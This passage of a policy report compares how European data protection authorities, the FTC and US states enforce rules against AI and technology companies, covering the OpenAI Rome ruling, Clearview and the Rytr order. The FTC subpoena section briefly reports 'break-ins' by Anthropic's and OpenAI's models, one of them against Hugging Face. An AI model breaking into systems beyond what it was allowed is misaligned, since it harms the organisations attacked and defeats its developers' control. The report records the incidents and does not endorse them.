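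Second, the CNPD had treated a fine as the automatic consequence of a breach, without considering whether a milder measure would do. Either failure was enough to annul the decision. The court also excluded one charge, about the right to object to advertising, because the CNPD had raised it as a separate breach only in the final decision, when Amazon could no longer respond. The judges would not assess negligence themselves because Amazon would then have lost the chance to appeal that assessment.

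CNPD (2026) responded that its main action had "borne fruit", because Amazon had obeyed the order to change its practices before the court ruled. By the hearing in January 2026 the company was asking users for consent, and both sides agreed that it complied. This supports the view that orders matter more than fines. But the process took more than seven years from the complaint, and the order cannot fully explain Amazon's compliance, because a judge had suspended the order's enforcement in December 2021.

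The CNPD can still fine Amazon again after the ruling if it finds negligence, and the confirmed breaches strengthen its case. Other fines from before December 2023 are at greater risk if the regulator did not examine fault, because the same objection could apply to them. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the judgment came six days before a Rome court annulled Italy's €15 million fine on OpenAI.

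In Ireland a fine is not payable until a court confirms it. By September 2026 companies had paid barely €20 million of the roughly €4.5 billion in fines the DPC had imposed, less than half a percent (The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026)). None of the Irish fines in the table can have been paid by then, since each is far larger than €20 million. Ofcom has also collected very little, because its small overseas targets ignore their fines, whereas Meta, Google and TikTok have large businesses in Ireland and can pay if they lose in court.

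Appeals take so long partly because Irish courts are still deciding what companies can appeal and how judges should review the DPC's decisions. In April 2026 the High Court ruled in LinkedIn's case that a company can appeal under the data protection act only against the fine, not the finding that it broke the law. It also gave judges wide scope to admit new evidence and replace the DPC's decision with their own. Both sides have appealed to the Supreme Court, which has agreed to hear the case without waiting for the Court of Appeal.

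The EU Court of Justice opened a further route to court in February 2026 when it ruled that WhatsApp could directly challenge a 2021 EDPB decision that had bound the DPC, according to the law firm Byrne Wallace Shields' *CJEU ruling on challenging EDPB decisions*. The EU's General Court must now consider the merits of that decision for the first time.

### New rules for cross-border cases

In November 2025 the EU adopted Regulation 2025/2518, which applies from 2 April 2027, to speed up cases under the one-stop shop. It gives authorities a common procedure and, for the first time, common deadlines. A lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. Simpler cases will follow a 12-month procedure. Authorities will also be able to close a complaint early if the company has already corrected the breach and the complainant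 does not object.

These limits would be a large change in Ireland. The DPC took about three and a half years over TikTok's data transfers and six over LinkedIn. Its September 2026 decision on Google closed an inquiry opened in 2020 into conduct that the regulator dated to May 2018 through February 2020 (Duball, *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*). Another case began in 2018, when a man complained that Facebook would not give him all his data, and had reached only a preliminary draft decision by May 2026. The draft proposed fines of up to €430 million, and Meta challenged it in court and lost (Law Society of Ireland, *Meta's challenge to DPC draft decision fails*, 2026).

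Setting a deadline does not give an authority the staff to meet it. Austria's authority already has a legal limit of six months and often exceeds it. The regulation also does not change national appeal procedures, which can take longer than the investigation. In the Amazon case, regulators took a little over three years from complaint to decision, and the courts took almost four and a half. The case is now back with the CNPD, which has not announced when it will decide.

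## Data protection authorities against AI companies

GDPR cases against AI companies have tended to follow one of two patterns. In some, a regulator issued an urgent order or opened talks, and the company changed its product or plans within weeks. In others, the regulator went on to impose a fine, but this took years, and the fine then failed in court or went unpaid. Italy's case against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed both patterns.

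### ChatGPT in Italy

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without an office in the EU. On 20 March 2023 a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of this from the press and opened a case on its own initiative (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024). On 30 March it issued an emergency order that temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users.

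OpenAI offered to cooperate, and on 11 April the Garante suspended the ban in return for a list of changes. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let users opt out of having their conversations used for training, and introduced an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. Chiara (2025) adds that users could delete their accounts permanently and object to the use of their data through a form on the website. OpenAI also named, for the first time, a legal basis for training its models. It chose "legitimate interest", a GDPR ground that lets an organisation use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned.

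The formal case moved much more slowly. The Garante sent OpenAI questions in April and October 2023 and received the answers in May and November. It brought charges on 26 January 2024, heard the company in April and reached its decision on 2 November, 19 months after the emergency order. It found that OpenAI had

- failed to report the March 2023 leak to the Garante,
- started training its models without identifying a legal basis,
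- told people too little about how it used their data,
- launched ChatGPT without a way to check users' ages, and
- never run an information campaign in the Italian media that the Garante had ordered for May 2023.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. Most of the charges concerned ChatGPT's first months, so the fine largely punished conduct that OpenAI had already begun to correct. It also punished OpenAI for failing to run an earlier campaign that the Garante had ordered.

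OpenAI appealed on ten grounds, and the appeal automatically suspended the order to run the campaign. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI supply a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full €15 million, payable on demand. The guarantee would have let the Garante collect the money easily if it had won. On 18 March 2026, almost three years after the leak, the court annulled the whole decision and released OpenAI from the guarantee.

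### Why the court annulled the fine

The full judgment of the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the Court of Rome, became public on 28 May. The court examined only OpenAI's first ground of appeal, that the Garante was the wrong authority to decide the case, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the leak. On 15 February 2024 Ireland's DPC recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's only establishment in Europe, which made the DPC the lead authority under the one-stop shop. The Garante had already brought its charges by then, but it did not reach a decision for more than eight months.

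The Garante had tried to deal with this by dividing the case. It sent Ireland the file on breaches it thought were still going on, and kept those it considered complete before 15 February 2024. It argued that the rules in force when a breach ends determine who may punish it, and that before that date every national authority could act against OpenAI.

The court disagreed. The GDPR has no rule for companies that open their first European base in the middle of a case, so the judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, treating it as an authoritative guide although such opinions are not a primary source of law. Under the opinion, an unfinished case passes to the new lead authority, and only a final decision fixes which authority is competent.

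The Garante pointed out that, according to the opinion, the question arises "mainly" with continuing breaches. The judge read "mainly" as describing the most common situation. Long-lasting breaches are more likely to overlap with a change of establishment, but the rule also covers breaches that have ended.

The judge also saw a practical problem with making competence depend on whether a breach was over. A court would have to examine the merits before it knew which authority was entitled to decide them, and several authorities could end up with parts of the same case. The judge rejected the Garante's argument about the rules in force at the time because only OpenAI's circumstances, not the GDPR, had changed between the breach and the decision.

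A national authority can still act on a purely local matter, in an emergency, or if the lead authority declines the case. The court found that none of these exceptions applied. It divided the legal costs between the parties because the questions were new.

Lawyers disagree about what happens to the charges now. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) argues that the file has merely been transferred to the DPC, which will presumably deal with it. In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), the legal scholars Christakis and Monga doubt that the DPC can. They argue that its competence comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, so it may not extend to conduct that ended before that establishment existed. They would like the EU Court of Justice to settle the point.

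Their argument is strongest for the leak. A company has 72 hours to report a leak, and according to PPC Land (2026), that period ended before OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary. If Christakis and Monga are right, no authority can punish the failure to report. The gap matters less for the charges about training and privacy notices, because OpenAI has continued to train models and inform users since February 2024, and the DPC can investigate what it does now.

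The judgment also gives other companies outside Europe an incentive to follow what PPC Land describes as a playbook. An AI company can launch across the EU without a base there, wait until national authorities start proceedings, and then open an office in the country of its choice, whose authority takes over every unfinished case. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* had already noted that OpenAI wanted the DPC to oversee its compliance, as Google, Apple, Meta and TikTok had before it.

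An AI company can shift oversight to another EU country's data protection authority by establishing itself there, but the establishment has to be real, and it gives regulators a local company to pursue. An authority also keeps its case if it decides before the move. Italy's Garante had ten and a half months between its emergency order and the Irish DPC's recognition of OpenAI Ireland, but it took 19 months to reach a decision.

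A single judge issued the ruling at first instance, and in June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court. No appeal has been reported since, but the Garante may have filed one without announcing it.

### The other ChatGPT inquiries

In the spring of 2023 the Spanish and Polish authorities and several German state authorities, like Italy's, opened inquiries into ChatGPT, and the French authority received at least five complaints. The Polish case began when a security researcher complained that ChatGPT had invented details of his life. In April 2023 the EDPB set up a task force to coordinate the inquiries. Its May 2024 report contained only preliminary views.

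After the DPC recognised OpenAI Ireland, other authorities sent it their files. The Court of Rome cited this as further evidence that the Garante should have done the same. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, only the Garante had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period by March 2026. Shortly after the Italian fine, an official at another authority had claimed that its decision was ready and would soon be published.

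One complaint about OpenAI did reach Ireland and ended in an amicable settlement. Someone complained to the Dutch authority in October 2023, and it passed the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) in April 2024. The DPC recorded the settlement under the EDPB's guidelines on 9 May 2025, 19 months after the complaint (Data Protection Commission, 2025). The DPC therefore does accept complaints made before OpenAI had a recognised European base. But the settlement did not test whether the DPC could have fined OpenAI for the same conduct, a power that Christakis and Monga question.

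### Talks and a court application in Ireland

Interventions by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) have relied much less on fines. Meta planned to train its language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in Europe, but agreed to pause the plan in June 2024 after intensive talks with the DPC.

The pause lasted almost a year, during which the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on how the GDPR applies to AI models. The opinion, adopted in December 2024, gave national authorities their first common framework for judging the training and use of models. Meta also revised its plan before it began training in May 2025, giving users clearer notices and an easier way to object, removing identifying details from the data and filtering the models' output.

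The DPC won a delay and better conditions, but not a ban. Meta still trained on the posts, and users who did not want theirs used had to see the notice and fill in a form to object.

X agreed to stop using Europeans' public posts to train Grok only after Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) went to court. The DPC made an urgent application to the High Court in August 2024, and the proceedings ended in September on the basis that X would suspend this use permanently. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead authority had used such powers against an AI system before.

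The dispute over Grok's training continued after the agreement. Reuters' *Irish regulator investigates X over use of EU personal data* (2025) reports that the DPC opened a formal inquiry in April 2025 into X's use of European users' data to train Grok. The DPC has not announced a decision in the 20 months since, whereas the High Court application got a result in about a month. In February 2026 the DPC opened a separate inquiry into sexualised images that X users made with Grok.

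The DPC has since made this kind of intervention routine. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a unit that supervises multinational technology companies and discusses new products with them before launch. Companies take part voluntarily, and the unit works separately from the DPC's formal inquiries. The unit recorded a significant increase in discussions about AI between 2021 and 2025.

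The latest result came on 4 December 2026. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages and emails that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, could read. After weeks of talks, they promised the Data Protection Commission (DPC) not to do so, according to *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026). The DPC was also concerned about people who write to someone with an agent without knowing that it can read their messages. Several companies also made promises about health data and other sensitive information, but talks on that subject continue.

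If the companies keep their promises, the DPC has stopped a serious intrusion before it happened, whereas a fine comes afterwards. But the statement does not name the companies, so users cannot tell whether they are covered, and outsiders cannot check whether the promises are kept. Users have to rely on the DPC to check, and some campaigners do not trust it. Niamh Sweeney, who according to PPC Land spent nearly eight years at Meta, has been one of its commissioners since September 2025, and noyb described her appointment as a lobbyist policing her own industry. Her career is not evidence that the DPC went easy on any company, but publishing the commitments would make that accusation easier to test.

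### Italy's later cases

The Garante has been the most active European authority on AI, and has acted against companies other than OpenAI. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American maker of the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data because it was worried about the effect on children and vulnerable people. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for using the data without a legal basis, providing a poor privacy notice and failing to check ages adequately. It opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the chatbot's model. No court ruling against the fine has been reported.

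DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, became popular in Europe in January 2025. When Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked what it did with personal data, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, within days of asking, the Garante banned it from processing Italians' data. The ban was still in force in March 2026, when the Cross-Border Data Forum described the service as effectively shut out of the Italian market.

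The emergency order against DeepSeek removed the service but did not make it comply. OpenAI had negotiated because it wanted its Italian users back, while DeepSeek did not engage. Other authorities have had no more success in finishing a case. In June 2026 about a dozen were investigating DeepSeek in parallel, with no lead authority because the company has no European establishment. Christakis and Monga point out that, under the Rome judgment, all of them would lose jurisdiction over their cases if DeepSeek opened an office in one EU country before they reached a decision.

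In July 2026 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Character Technologies, the American company behind the chatbot Character.AI, €158,000. Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* reports that the company gave users too little information, assessed risks late, had weak age checks and delayed appointing an EU representative. The company corrected some of these faults during the investigation. It has 120 days to report on its fixes for the rest, including stricter default privacy settings for minors.

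The Garante has also fined the smaller AI companies behind Replika and Character.AI. It could do so because neither had a European establishment that would have given the case to another authority. Commenting on the Rome judgment, PPC Land wrote that eight years of GDPR enforcement against major AI providers had produced only one final sanction, now annulled. That may hold for the largest companies and for the launch of ChatGPT, but it leaves out these two fines.

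The Garante has also fined a company whose main EU establishment is in another member state. On 14 November 2026 it fined Meta €805 million because the Facebook app on Android phones had scanned users' photo galleries to suggest posts without asking specifically for permission. Meta argued that the case belonged to the Irish DPC. *Italy's Garante fines Meta €805m over Facebook access to Android photos* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Garante rejected this because it had relied on the EU's ePrivacy rules, which protect information stored on a person's device and have no one-stop shop.

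The Meta decision came 16 months after the investigation began and rested on the Garante's own technical analysis of the app. Meta must ask for consent again within 60 days and leave the feature off by default. The decision does not cover AI training, and Meta denies using the photos for that. But the same legal route would apply to an AI assistant that reads what is on a phone without proper consent, wherever in Europe the company behind it is based. It would not apply to scraping posts from the web, which does not require reading a user's device.

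### Clearview AI and the problem of collection

Clearview AI, a company based in New York, has copied billions of photographs from websites and social networks without asking the people in them. Its software turns each face into a set of measurements. A police officer who uploads a photo of a stranger can find other pictures of the same person, with links to where they appeared.

The GDPR covers companies outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people inside it. Clearview has no European base and therefore no lead authority, so each national authority could act for its own territory.

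| Country | Date of fine | Amount | Further steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Order to delete data |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Still in the courts |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Order to delete data |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | €5.2 million more in 2023 for ignoring an order |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Threat of up to €5.1 million more |

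The four EU fines against Clearview and the French penalty total €95.7 million. None of the authorities has announced that the company paid anything, and its chief lawyer called the Dutch fine unenforceable.

European regulators can fine companies that they cannot easily force to pay. Clearview has no bank account or property in Europe to seize, so a foreign court would have to enforce the fine, as with Ofcom's overseas targets. American courts traditionally refuse to collect another country's penalties, and the laws under which most US states recognise foreign money judgments exclude fines. No treaty between the EU and the United States provides for collecting data protection fines. The GDPR requires companies like Clearview to appoint a representative in the EU, who receives the regulator's letters but is not liable for the fine.

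Clearview also has little to lose by ignoring the orders. It sells mainly to American police forces and can keep Europeans' photographs in its database without having European customers. A ban from the European market would therefore hurt it much less than it would hurt a chatbot company with millions of users there.

Regulators and campaigners have therefore looked for people they can reach. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for using Clearview. Such fines work against local customers but cannot force Clearview to delete anything. The Dutch authority has said it was looking into whether Clearview's directors could be personally liable.

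In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. The GDPR lets member states add their own criminal penalties, and Austrian law makes some illegal uses of personal data a crime. The company has no assets in Europe, but a criminal case could put its managers at risk of arrest if they travelled there. Prosecutors are not obliged to bring charges in response to the complaint, and they would have to prove that particular people were guilty.

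The United Kingdom is the only one of these countries where Clearview has fought its fine in court. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection authority, fined the company in May 2022 and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. A tribunal overturned both measures in October 2023. Clearview's customers were all foreign police and security bodies or their contractors, and the tribunal held that the law did not extend to work for foreign states.

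In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed this ruling. It held that the exemption for foreign states does not protect a private company that sells to them, and that Clearview's service is related to monitoring people's behaviour in the UK. It sent the case back for a decision on the remaining issues, but Clearview has since obtained permission to go to the Court of Appeal. The UK litigation has so far concerned whether the ICO has jurisdiction over Clearview. Even if the ICO wins completely, it would still have to collect its unpaid fine from an American company.

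### Quick orders or final decisions

In these cases, quick measures changed companies' behaviour more than fines did. Italy's emergency order and Ireland's talks and court application each changed how a company handled data within a few days to a few weeks. The €15 million fine led to no changes beyond those the emergency order had already brought about, and the fines on Clearview did not change how it handled data.

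This comparison is somewhat unfair to fines. Talks look better partly because regulators tend to negotiate with companies that are willing to, and the hard cases do not end that way. The prospect of a large fine is also one reason companies negotiate, and Meta had already received very large fines from the DPC by 2024. If companies came to believe that courts always overturn fines, talks might become less productive. PPC Land cites a count by the firm Alliance Risk in which about €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines had been annulled or was still under challenge. Most of that €2.8 billion was still under challenge, though, and could still be upheld.

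Emergency orders also expire sooner once a company has a European base. The Garante could keep its ban on DeepSeek in force for more than a year because the company had no lead authority. An urgent measure against OpenAI today would be limited to three months.

The argument for final decisions is that they show other companies what the law requires. The Cross-Border Data Forum credits the regulators with real changes, but finds that there is still little formal enforcement to show the wider market where the limits lie. OpenAI named legitimate interest as its legal basis in 2023, and Meta changed its plans in 2024 and 2025, but the regulator did not obtain a court ruling in either case on whether the training was lawful. The EDPB's 2024 opinion offers guidance but does not decide whether any particular company has broken the law.

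The drawback of this became clear in December 2026. The DPC was certain that training on private messages breaks the GDPR, but it had to obtain a promise from each company in turn, and companies that did not talk to it have promised nothing. A court judgment on the question would let the DPC hold every developer to the same rule, and people whose messages had ended up in a model could rely on it to claim damages.

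A final decision creates that kind of precedent only if it survives on the merits. In March 2026, courts annulled two large fines. The Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's fine but confirmed most of the breaches, so advertisers can still learn from the ruling what the law requires. The Rome court annulled OpenAI's fine without ruling on the breaches, so AI developers learned only which authority would handle their cases. For a regulator that wants to set a precedent, being the right authority and proving fault therefore matter more than the size of the fine.

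## The United States: the Federal Trade Commission and the states

The United States has no federal AI law like the EU's and no national data protection authority. Its main civil enforcer against companies that cause harm with AI is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer and competition agency founded in 1914. In 1938 Congress gave the FTC power to stop "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the agency now applies that standard to chatbots, facial recognition and AI laboratories. State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, enforce similar state consumer laws.

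### How an FTC case works

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Because neither test depends on the technology used, the FTC could act on AI without waiting for a new law. But the tests don't specify in advance what precautions a developer should take.

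An investigation often begins with a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena that can require documents, written answers or testimony. If the staff find enough evidence, the commissioners vote on a complaint, which goes either to a federal court or to the FTC's own administrative judge. Many companies settle by accepting a consent order, which restricts their conduct without an admission of guilt. The FTC publishes a draft order for comment before making it final. Orders usually last 20 years, and each later violation can cost the company more than $50,000.

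The case against Workado, a company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, followed this route in 2025. Workado advertised the tool as 98 percent accurate, but independent testing found it was 53 percent accurate, according to the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. The final order bars the company from making misleading claims about its products and requires it to tell eligible customers about the settlement.

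The FTC then has to check that companies obey. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it reviewed more than 360 matters involving about 1,700 defendants. It also filed about 50 new consumer protection complaints and received more than 9.2 million reports of fraud, identity theft and unwanted calls for the database it shares with police and regulators. Like Ofcom, it uses reports from the public to choose targets but does not resolve each report.

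The FTC's main weakness is in recovering money for victims. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in a case against AMG Capital Management that the FTC could no longer use its usual court route to win refunds. The agency can still win refunds if a company breaks a specific FTC rule. For other unfair or deceptive conduct, it must first win an administrative case, then sue again and put a dollar figure on the loss. In 2025 the FTC settled with Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, which it had accused of failing to block thousands of images of child abuse and of people who had not consented. According to the FTC Office of Inspector General's *FY 2025 Report on the FTC's Top Management and Performance Challenges* (2026), the FTC won no money for the victims because it could not quantify their loss.

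### Staff and technologists

The FTC grew under its previous chair, Lina Khan, and has since shrunk. The yearly figures below come from the FTC, except the 2026 staffing level, which is the number Congress funded according to *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027* (2026), by the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

| Fiscal year | Budget from Congress | Staff (FTE) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $310 million | 1,101 |
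| 2022 | $376.5 million | 1,119 |
| 2023 | $430 million | 1,217 |
| 2024 | $425.7 million | 1,292 |
| 2025 | $425.7 million | 1,225 |
| 2026 | $383.6 million | 1,100 |

The 2025 figure understates the decline because it counts people who left during the year. About 250 employees left in that fiscal year, nearly double the usual number, after the agency offered them money to go. It hired three lawyers between January and September 2025. The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in May 2025 that about 1,100 staff was a healthy level and that Khan had hired more people than the agency could afford, as Godoy reported for Reuters.

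Most of these people do not work on AI. The 2027 budget request assigns 583 posts to consumer protection, including 71 to privacy and identity protection and 69 to advertising. The privacy team is less than a third the size of Australia's eSafety, although the United States has about twelve times Australia's population. These figures are optimistic because the FTC based them on the larger 2025 budget.

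Khan set up the Office of Technology in 2023 to give investigators technical help. According to Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*, the agency planned to hire about 12 people, including software engineers, data scientists and AI experts, which would roughly double its number of technologists.

It is unclear how many staff the office still has. It lost some when the FTC dismissed around a dozen people across four of its offices in early 2025 (Nextgov/FCW's *FTC removes around a dozen staff* (2025)). PYMNTS's *FTC Appoints Jake Denton as Chief Technology Officer* (2025) reports that Denton, a former researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replaced the founding chief, Stephanie Nguyen. By May 2026 Ian Mason held the post in an acting capacity, according to the FTC's *Bureau Directors*. The 2027 budget request gives no separate figure for the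 office.

The FTC can also hire expert witnesses for individual cases, but their cost has been a recurring problem since at least 2018. It has responded by using its own experts more often, mainly in competition cases. Its hiring plans also focus mainly on competition. Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the agency needed nearly $45 million more to pay for expensive lawsuits and to recruit antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals.

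### Facial recognition and false claims about AI

The FTC brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, more often in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods, and that staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers as a result. It called Rite Aid's use of the system unfair because the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm, such as testing the system's accuracy.

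In December 2023 Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. The case showed that a law from 1938 could be applied to a biased algorithm, but the order came more than three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the system. The company closed its last stores in 2025, while the ban was still in force.

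In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Three concerned schemes that promised customers easy income from online shops run with the help of AI. In one of these, Ascend Ecom and its owners agreed to a $25 million judgment, partly suspended because they could not pay, and a ban on selling business opportunities. In a fourth case, DoNotPay paid $193,000 over its claim to offer a "robot lawyer". These cases suited an agency with long experience of fraud. They required little knowledge of how AI works, because the FTC only had to show that the product did not do what the seller promised.

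### The reversal of the Rytr order

The fifth case, unlike the others, concerned a writing assistant, sold by Rytr, that could produce customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the reviews contained specific details unrelated to anything the user had typed in. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. The FTC argued that Rytr was giving others the means to deceive the public, and the order barred it from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews.

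The commissioners split three to two. Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, argued that the FTC was condemning a general tool because someone might misuse it, and that the complaint did not identify any false review that a customer had posted. The majority thought the feature was obviously likely to be used for deception, since a review full of invented details has few honest uses.

In December 2025, a year after the order became final, the FTC under Chairman Ferguson set it aside. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House had directed the agency to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC said that the complaint had not met the legal standard and that the order burdened a young industry.

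The objection about evidence has force, since generating a review is not the same as publishing it. The claim about innovation is weaker, because the order did not restrict the rest of Rytr's product. The case rested on the theory that a company can be liable for supplying a tool for deception. That theory could also apply to software for cloning voices or faking documents, so the reversal matters for other AI harms. The FTC has not abandoned the theory entirely, but a supplier can now cite Rytr to argue that only the user is to blame.

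### Companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. The FTC issued the orders under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of a breach. It asked how the companies test their products for harm to children and how they make money from users' attention.

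eSafety published the answers to its own questions to companion services within about five months. The FTC does not appear to have published its findings yet. Its studies are usually slow: one on the middlemen in the prescription drug trade began in 2022 and produced its first interim report in July 2024. The FTC's study covers much larger companies, so it may prove more useful in the end, but children's use of the products is changing faster than that.

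### The Take It Down Act

Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed a year earlier, has required platforms that host users' content to remove intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a victim's request. The duty also covers copies of the image (Hays Post's *Was your intimate image shared online without your consent?* (2026)). The FTC enforces this duty, while the Justice Department handles the Act's criminal side, as the FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) explains.

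The victim first asks the platform to remove the image. If it is still up after 48 hours, she can report the platform through a dedicated website, according to the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The FTC punishes platforms that miss the deadline but, unlike eSafety, does not ask them to remove particular images. Because the Act treats a missed deadline like a breach of an FTC rule, the agency can seek civil penalties for a first offence, without having to calculate the victim's loss as it would have had to in the Aylo case.

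The FTC estimated that its new duty would require about $10 million to build a secure reporting system, develop procedures for victims and hire trained staff. Congress told it to spend at least that much from a budget 10 percent smaller than the year before, which left about 12 percent less for the agency's other work. In April 2026, a month before the duty took effect, the FTC was still looking for staff with the right skills.

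By 20 May the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. It does not appear to have published complaint totals or taken a platform to court under the Act by early December, so the effect on victims is unknown. The lack of public activity could mean that platforms are removing images promptly, that victims don't know where to report, or that investigations are under way. Civil liberties groups have also warned that the 48-hour deadline encourages platforms to delete lawful material without checking the request, and complaint figures alone would not show whether this is happening.

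The Act applies to platforms that host the images, so it may not cover a nudify website that gives the finished picture to its user. Minnesota has tried to close this gap by banning nudification technology, and xAI has challenged the ban in court. Masnick (2026), who writes about free speech and technology, calls nudify apps harmful but considers the ban unconstitutionally broad.

### The subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic

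On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since that summer over risks to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had by then reported the break-ins by their models. The day before the FTC's confirmation, technology leaders had signed an agreement at the White House to regulate themselves (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

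The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (Curi 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). OpenAI promised to cooperate constructively (Stanciuc 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It also sent such demands to people at other AI companies, but did not name them (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

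The request for marketing materials points to deception, the easiest case to bring. The FTC can allege deception if a company advertised safeguards that it did not have, much as it did with Workado's accuracy figure. An unfairness case would be harder because the FTC would have to show that the break-ins caused, or were likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers, and the known victims were organisations such as Hugging Face. The European Commission has a more direct route because the AI Act requires the largest developers to assess and reduce serious risks, though the research exemption may be an obstacle.

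The FTC was no slower than the AI Office, whose request about the Hugging Face break-in also went out in October. In both cases, the first demand gives little indication of when a decision will follow.

The inquiry also has a political side. Ferguson co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a body created by Trump that announced in October that all AI companies must report incidents immediately. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably remain the target of disproportionate government scrutiny. It is the only company the FTC has confirmed in connection with the testimony demands, but the agency subpoenaed OpenAI on the same day and on the same subjects, so it is unclear from the public record whether the FTC has singled Anthropic out. A company would find it harder to make this complaint about European data protection authorities, which are legally independent of their governments.

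### The states

State attorneys general can often win money where the FTC cannot. Since the 2021 ruling, the FTC has worked with state enforcers that have their own powers to obtain refunds or penalties. States have also brought AI cases alone. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarising patient records, over its claims about the tool's accuracy. In 2025 Massachusetts won $2.5 million from the student lender Earnest after alleging that its automated underwriting disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. California's attorney general has acted against xAI over Grok's sexualised images.

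The largest state action against an AI company so far began on 14 October 2026, the same day as the FTC's subpoenas. Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches users, including teenagers, to harm themselves and others, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for younger users that many competitors lack, and that policy should cover the whole industry. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June.

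The eight states suing OpenAI rely on state consumer law, the same kind of law that states had used against social media companies (BNN Bloomberg, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI*, 2026). Their suits followed Meta's $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026), which gives OpenAI a strong reason to take them seriously. But 42 attorneys general joined the litigation against Meta in 2023, far more than are suing OpenAI, and the eight separate suits will go before eight judges, who may disagree about the same chatbot. The Meta litigation also took years, during which children kept using its products.

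California is the only state with a dedicated privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters created in 2020 with a guaranteed budget of at least $10 million a year. It is the nearest American equivalent to a European data protection authority. Its best-known fines, including $1.35 million against the retailer Tractor Supply in 2025, were for ordinary privacy failings such as poor opt-out procedures. Its main work on AI is a set of rules for companies that use automated systems to make significant decisions about people, for example on jobs or loans. Companies must comply from January 2027, so it is not yet clear how the agency will enforce the rules.

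### Speed and expertise

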